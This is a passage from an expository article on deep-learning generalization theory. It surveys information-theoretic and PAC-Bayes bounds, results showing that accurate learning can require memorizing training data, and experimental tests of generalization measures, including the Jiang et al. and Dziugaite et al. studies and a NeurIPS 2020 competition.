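The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the final weights, as in PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks. Haghifam and colleagues constructed a second problem, in which the number of weights grows exponentially with n, where this also fails. Noise weak enough to leave the loss almost unchanged is too weak to hide the training data, and stronger noise changes the loss by an amount that doesn't shrink with more data. No noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data source. PAC-Bayes bounds that use the average posterior as the prior fail on the same problem. Versions of the group's 2019 and 2020 bounds adapted to convex problems also fail, on the example with single coordinates.

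These are worst cases with far more weights than examples, and they are compatible with the nonvacuous bounds for particular networks. But they show that an algorithm can generalize well even when its weights reveal the training set, so having little information about the data in the weights is sufficient for generalization but not necessary. Haghifam and colleagues concluded that their results cast some doubt on using Gaussian noise to study SGD in deep learning.

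### When accuracy requires memorization

Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) showed in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that accurate learning sometimes requires an algorithm to store a lot of information about its training data, so replacing gradient descent with another algorithm doesn't always help. They constructed a convex problem in which every algorithm that reliably gets within ε of the lowest possible risk has a CMI of at least order 1/ε² on some data source, provided that the number of weights is at least of order n² log n. The smallest training set that allows this accuracy also has order 1/ε² examples. An algorithm that needs no more data than that must therefore retain information about a constant fraction of its examples, which makes its CMI bound vacuous. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at no less than a fixed rate,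 the lower bound on CMI and the number of examples needed are both of order 1/ε.

The task is essentially to find the average direction of a cloud of points. Each of a point's d coordinates is either +1/√d or −1/√d, and the probability of a plus is within 6ε of one half. An accurate answer has to align with the true average, but the algorithm can learn about that average only from the training points. Because there are many coordinates and each is only slightly biased, the answer inevitably also aligns with the training points' chance deviations from the true average.

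A high CMI alone doesn't prove that anyone can recognize individual examples, because the information could be spread thinly over all of them. Attias and colleagues therefore defined a game in which an attacker who knows the data source receives the trained weights and one example, and must decide whether the example was in the training set or newly drawn. They designed an attacker that, with at least a constant probability, identifies a constant fraction of the training examples, and that almost never mistakes a new example for a training example. An algorithm with many more than 1/ε² examples can still avoid memorizing a fixed share of them by training on a random subset and ignoring the rest.

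In a talk titled *The dynamics of memorization and generalization in deep learning*, Dziugaite (2024) said this work suggests that eliminating memorization entirely "may not be feasible". She proposed reducing unwanted memorization through better selection of training data and efficient unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen examples after training. She also considered whether pruning, the removal of weights, could selectively delete memorized examples, and how this would affect a model's recall of facts compared with its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Because the theorem covers specially constructed convex problems, it supports the possibility that memorization can't be eliminated in deep networks but doesn't prove it.

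In *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), again including Dziugaite and Roy, found how accurate an algorithm can be before it must memorize training examples. A differentially private algorithm, on which no single example has much influence, doesn't memorize in this sense, but privacy reduces accuracy. For n examples and d weights, with d larger than n, the lowest achievable excess risk is of order 1/√n without privacy and about √d/n with it. For 10,000 examples and a million weights, these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Voitovych and colleagues proved that in some problems, every algorithm with an excess risk α between these two levels allows an attacker to identify on the order of 1/α² training examples, which is a constant fraction of the 10,000 when α is near 0.01. If an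 excess risk above 0.1 is acceptable, a private algorithm can achieve it without memorizing any examples.

They also found that this sharp division doesn't hold for classification. Some classes of predictors with a small VC dimension can't be learned privately at all, yet the number of examples an attacker can identify need only be on the order of the VC dimension times log² n, which is a small fraction of a large training set.

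Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) give a more general explanation of why accuracy can force memorization in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. Suppose training examples are such weak evidence about their unknown source that anything computed from them contains at most 1% as much information about the source as about the examples. Then a model with one nat of information about the source must contain at least 100 nats about its training data.

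### Compressing the weights

In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) replied that the CMI approach can be repaired. They project the trained weights onto a few random directions, add noise there, and map the result back to the original space. Their bound adds the CMI of this compressed model, which is small because the model has so few dimensions, to the difference between the generalization gaps of the compressed and original models. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy used a similar surrogate argument to defend uniform convergence.

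For the problems of Attias and colleagues, a single random direction is enough, and the gap is at most 8LR/√n for any algorithm and any data source. In the example with 20,000 coordinates, this gives a bound of 0.8. The true gap is about 0.1, so the bound is loose, but it now shrinks at the right rate. For a wider family of problems that includes nonconvex losses, the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

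Sefidgaran and colleagues also argued that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. For any algorithm on the basic problem of Attias and colleagues, they constructed a compressed version that has nearly the same gap on average but doesn't let an attacker reliably identify a fixed share of the training examples. The two results are consistent because the theorem about the attacker requires weights of bounded size, and the compressed model's weights can be much larger. Even without that restriction, memorization is unavoidable in some convex problems, because Attias and colleagues also proved their lower limit on CMI for algorithms with unrestricted weights.

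Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, strengthened the guarantee against attackers. Suppose the CMI is small compared with n, and an attacker has an 80% chance of labeling at least half of the training examples as "used". For large n, the argument of Sefidgaran and colleagues implies that the attacker also has at least a 20% chance of wrongly labeling about a quarter of the new examples as "used". Liu and colleagues raised these figures to almost half of the new examples and a probability close to 80%, so the attacker does little better than guessing.

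Liu and colleagues' method relies on the fact that reducing two distributions to the answer to a single yes-or-no question can't make them easier to tell apart. The method gives tighter inequalities than earlier work for several measures of divergence, but for the KL divergence, which the mutual-information and CMI bounds use, the basic inequality only matches the best one already known. They wrote that numerical work is still needed to investigate how tight their bounds are for practical algorithms.

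## Testing whether a theory explains generalization

Theorists often defend a vacuous bound by arguing that its constants are crude but it depends on the right quantities. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues made this defence testable by experiment in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). If a quantity explains generalization, it should rise when a change to the training setup widens the generalization gap and fall when a change narrows it. They call any quantity used to predict the gap in this way a generalization measure, whether or not it comes from a theorem.

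They placed a good theory between two extremes, a VC bound and a held-out test set. A VC bound uses almost nothing about the data or the training algorithm, so it would apply very widely if it worked. But it predicts badly, because it is vacuous and gets the effects of width and depth wrong. A held-out test set predicts the risk very well, but the calculation depends on every learned weight and doesn't show what would happen with a wider network or different data. Finding out requires training and testing a new network. A useful theory would use some facts about the data or the algorithm and ignore the rest, at some loss of precision.

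### The support vector machine example

Dziugaite and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the support vector machine (SVM). This classifier scores each input x by taking its inner product with a weight vector w, and predicts +1 or −1 according to the score's sign. Training picks the shortest w that gives every training example a score with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1. An example's distance from the decision boundary is the magnitude of its score divided by the length of w, so the shortest w leaves the widest margin around the boundary.

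The best explanation of why an SVM generalizes depends on the situation. If there are many more examples than coordinates, the VC dimension is enough. If the SVM does equally well as the number of coordinates keeps growing, the VC bound can't explain why, but a bound based on the margin can, because it depends on ρ‖w\*‖ and not on the number of coordinates. Here ρ is the largest length of an input, and w\* is a weight vector that separates the whole data source with scores of at least 1.

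Since w\* is unknown, one can replace it with the learned vector w to get a computable bound. If ρ is 1 and w has length 10, multiplying w by ten raises ρ‖w‖ from 10 to 100 and makes the bound much worse, yet every score keeps its sign, so the predictions and the risk stay the same. The length of w depends on the data and the SVM's training rule. It can track the risk well as long as that rule sets it, but not after someone rescales the weights.

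Dziugaite and colleagues proposed specifying a family of experimental settings and requiring a measure to predict well in every one of them. Requiring it to survive every conceivable intervention would rule out measures that work well in a range of ordinary conditions, so they didn't conclude that bounds that fail this stricter test are worthless.

### Average scores

Their study responded to *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), in which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. The main set contained 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of settings of seven hyperparameters (choices a researcher makes before training), with three values for each. The hyperparameters were batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width.

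For each pair of networks, a measure gets +1 if it ranks them in the same order as their generalization gaps and −1 if it ranks them in the opposite order. A plain average over all pairs can be misleading, because a measure that captures only depth, and guesses between networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, averaged the results for each of the seven hyperparameters, and then averaged those seven numbers. The depth-only measure then scores 0.11.

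The table gives some of their results. Sharpness here depends on how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%, and the scaled version measures changes relative to the size of each weight. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each route from input to output, then adds up the products. The spectral bound multiplies the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input.

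| Measure | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Width | Average over all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled sharpness | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness bound | −0.36 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Number of parameters | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.43 |

Measures based on sharpness, including PAC-Bayes ones, did best overall. The spectral bound, which comes from a respected line of theory, tended to predict the wrong direction for all seven hyperparameters. But an average can hide failures. The sharpness bound scored a respectable 0.40 overall, yet it was wrong about dropout roughly two times out of three.

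### Scoring a measure by its worst setting

Dziugaite and colleagues kept the ranking task and changed the summary. In their study a setting is one specific change with everything else fixed, such as going from three blocks of layers to four at a given width, learning rate, dataset and training-set size. They trained ten networks on each side of the change, with different random seeds, which gives 100 pairs. The sign-error is the average over those pairs of

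½ [ 1 − sign(change in gap) · sign(change in measure) ].

The sign-error is 0 if the measure always predicts the right direction, 1 if it is always wrong and about 0.5 if it guesses at random. The robust sign-error is the largest sign-error across all settings.

Suppose a measure is always right in 95 of 100 settings and always wrong in the other five. Its average sign-error is only 0.05, but its robust sign-error is 1. If all five failures involve going from four blocks to five, the measure is wrong about the effect of that change, and a researcher who saw only the average would not know to look for the reason.

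The experiment covered five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes from 6,250 to 50,000, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Each of the 1,000 combinations was run with ten seeds, for a total of 10,000 training runs, of which 300 failed to train fully and were left out. There were 16,000 settings and about 1.6 million comparisons for the 24 measures, counting each change in both directions.

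Many of these comparisons were too close to decide, because a test set of 10,000 images gives only an estimate of the risk. Dziugaite and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to discard pairs whose order was too uncertain, in practice those that differed by less than about two percentage points. They gave more weight to pairs with larger differences and dropped any setting with too few usable pairs. Only 328 of the 4,000 width settings remained, because the networks were all so overparameterized that changing the width hardly affected how well they generalized.

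Every one of the 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that in at least one setting it got the direction wrong every time. The details are more informative than this headline:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Some based on the size of the weights failed, mainly for small networks, because they grew with the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem in a study designed to look for it.
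- Depth was hard for all the measures, and many failed in most settings. One PAC-Bayes measure of flatness did well for the change from three blocks to four and failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfit badly.
- All the measures had a robust sign-error close to 1 for width, even in the settings that remained after the noise filter.
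- Measures based on weight norms were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

Scoring a measure by its maximum error over thousands of settings is severe, because one bad setting can fail a measure that works nearly everywhere else. Dziugaite and colleagues used this score to find failures and then studied where they occurred. On SVHN alone, some measures were quite robust in 90% of the settings. They separately tested whether a measure could predict the size of the generalization gap after a single rescaling shared by all the networks. Many measures had a smaller worst-case error than a constant guess, and the path norm and flatness measures were among the best.

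The two studies differ in other ways besides the choice between an average and a maximum. Jiang and colleagues analysed CIFAR-10 and SVHN separately, didn't filter out noisy comparisons, used dropout in most of their networks, and didn't vary the size of the training set. These differences may explain why they found measures that predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 well, while Dziugaite and colleagues found none that predicted it much better than a coin flip, even on average. Both studies found that the path norm and flatness measures did fairly well on average and that spectral measures did poorly.

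### A public competition

Dziugaite and Roy were also among the ten organizers of a NeurIPS 2020 contest led by Yiding Jiang and described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret et al., 2020). Entrants submitted a program that took a trained network and its training images and returned a number that was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The organizers ran the programs on networks the entrants had never seen, trained on pictures of flowers, pets and clothing as well as on CIFAR-10. All the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so training error was no help in predicting the gap, yet two networks with the same architecture could differ by as much as 20 points in test accuracy.

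The score measured how much a program's ranking of two networks revealed about the true ranking to someone who already knew some of the hyperparameters, such as depth and learning rate. The organizers took the lowest value over different choices of known hyperparameters, then averaged over the groups of networks. A program that only detected depth would score zero, because its rankings would add no information once the depth was known.

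Entries didn't need a theorem, and the organizers welcomed black-box methods, so a winning program could predict generalization without explaining it. In *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), Jiang, Natekar, Dziugaite and colleagues described the three best entries and the common ways of failing. They still judged that conventional statistical learning theory does not satisfactorily explain generalization.

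### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues asked whether the measures do badly because theorists haven't found the right one. They proved that for overparameterized models, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned predictor can be close to the true risk for every algorithm and every data source.

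An example with 1,000 images, each labeled "yes" or "no", illustrates the idea. The class of predictors can produce every possible labeling, and the training set contains 500 of the images. One algorithm always returns the same labeling, which happens to be correct for every image, so its risk is zero. Another returns an arbitrary labeling that fits the 500 training images. It is wrong on about half of the others, so its risk is about 25%. In both cases the bound's inputs are 500 labeled images and a predictor that fits them perfectly, so the bound cannot distinguish the two cases. Any estimate must therefore be off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues showed that this kind of failure affects about half of the combinations of algorithm and data source in their construction.

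Knowing the learning algorithm makes it easier to find a tight bound, but doesn't guarantee that one exists. Consider parity functions, which depend on whether an input has an odd number of ones among certain chosen bits. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions fit the training data, so an algorithm has to favour some of them. The risk can be zero if the true function is a favoured one and is 50% otherwise, but the training data may be the same in both cases. So if an algorithm learns some parity functions well, no bound on its risk can be tight for all of them. This result also applies to some neural networks, since they can learn parities with SGD.

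Gastpar and colleagues recommended that every new bound state the data sources or algorithms for which it is meant to be tight. They acknowledged other possible readings, including that tightness everywhere is not an important goal. Their theorems don't rule out a measure that ranks networks correctly in a limited family of settings, which is what Dziugaite and colleagues were looking for. The two groups agree that testing on held-out data gives little insight into why an algorithm generalizes. Gastpar and colleagues call a validation set a "post hoc measurement."

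### Whether existing theory is already enough

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argued that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He recommends using a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie near a simple curve, the fit uses mostly low powers and predicts well. If the data are pure noise, it uses the high powers and fits the noise perfectly. The polynomial, which nobody finds mysterious, therefore behaves much like the networks in the random-label experiment.

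PAC-Bayes and related bounds encode the same preference in the prior, and Wilson pointed out that they pass the random-label test that VC dimension fails. He also cited a 2022 compression bound by Lotfi and co-authors that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10. In other experiments he cited, researchers drew weights at random until some fit the data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by SGD.

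Wilson and Dziugaite agree that a bound has to be evaluated on real networks, but they expect different things from it. A bound based on compressed size explains why a network that compresses well has low risk, though it doesn't predict which changes to training will produce such a network. Wilson called it an open question why larger networks seem to tend more strongly toward compressible solutions, and he also described their ability to learn useful representations of data as still poorly understood.

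Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, questioned how much tight compression bounds explain. They split the bound of Lotfi and co-authors into the compressed network's training error and a penalty for its complexity. As the training set grew, the training error rose toward the test error, while the KL divergence in the penalty hardly changed. The bound was tight largely because the compressed network no longer fit its training data closely. But the bound was meant to explain why the original network generalizes even though it does fit the data closely.

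They also found that small changes to training could greatly change a measure while leaving the test error almost the same. For a 50-layer network trained on pictures of clothing with SGD, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, another common optimizer, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the training set grew. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started at 100,000 or more and fell by a factor of about 10,000.

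Zhang and Louis proved that the SVM rescaling trick has a counterpart in deep learning. In networks whose predictions don't depend on the overall scale of the weights, a matched schedule of learning rates and weight decay can make the weights enormous while producing the same predictor at every step. Measures that depend on the size of the weights then become enormous too, for reasons unrelated to generalization.

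One PAC-Bayes measure held up better under changes to the optimizer, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, even though CIFAR-10 is much harder. Stability alone isn't enough. Parameter count is perfectly stable, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments it usually predicted the wrong direction.

The bound that did best in their tests is based on the probability that randomly drawn weights would fit the training set. Madhow and Wang's analysis of randomly selected networks depends on the same probability. Harder data make the probability smaller and the bound larger. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly and fell along with the error as the training set grew. But it is defined without reference to the optimizer or the learning rate, so it can't predict their effects. Zhang and Louis also computed it with an approximation that treats the network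 as infinitely wide, which leaves out the learning of new features.

### Predicting how a model will behave

Dziugaite and colleagues hoped that better tests of theories would eventually lead to more reliable models in critical applications "where accuracy must be predictable". That was still far off when Dziugaite wrote, in the abstract of a talk at Oxford (Dziugaite, 2021, *Distribution-dependent generalization bounds for noisy, iterative learning algorithms*), that there was "as yet, no satisfying theory" of when standard algorithms such as SGD work and when they overfit.

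Even a theory that settled this would have a narrow scope, because the theorems concern average error on new examples from the same source as the training data. The 2020 study has the same limit, although it calls its settings "environments". When the dataset changes from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the researchers train and test a new network only on SVHN. The competition's organizers gave self-driving cars in unfamiliar conditions as a reason to study generalization, but their score also used training and test images from the same dataset.

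A bound on the average error also doesn't show which inputs the classifier gets wrong. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a classifier misreads at most 5% of road signs in images from a particular source, and 2% of those images show signs covered in snow. The classifier could misread every snowy sign and still satisfy the guarantee. If half the signs are snowy in winter, its error rate could exceed 50% without contradicting the theorem, because the images no longer come from the source that the theorem assumed.
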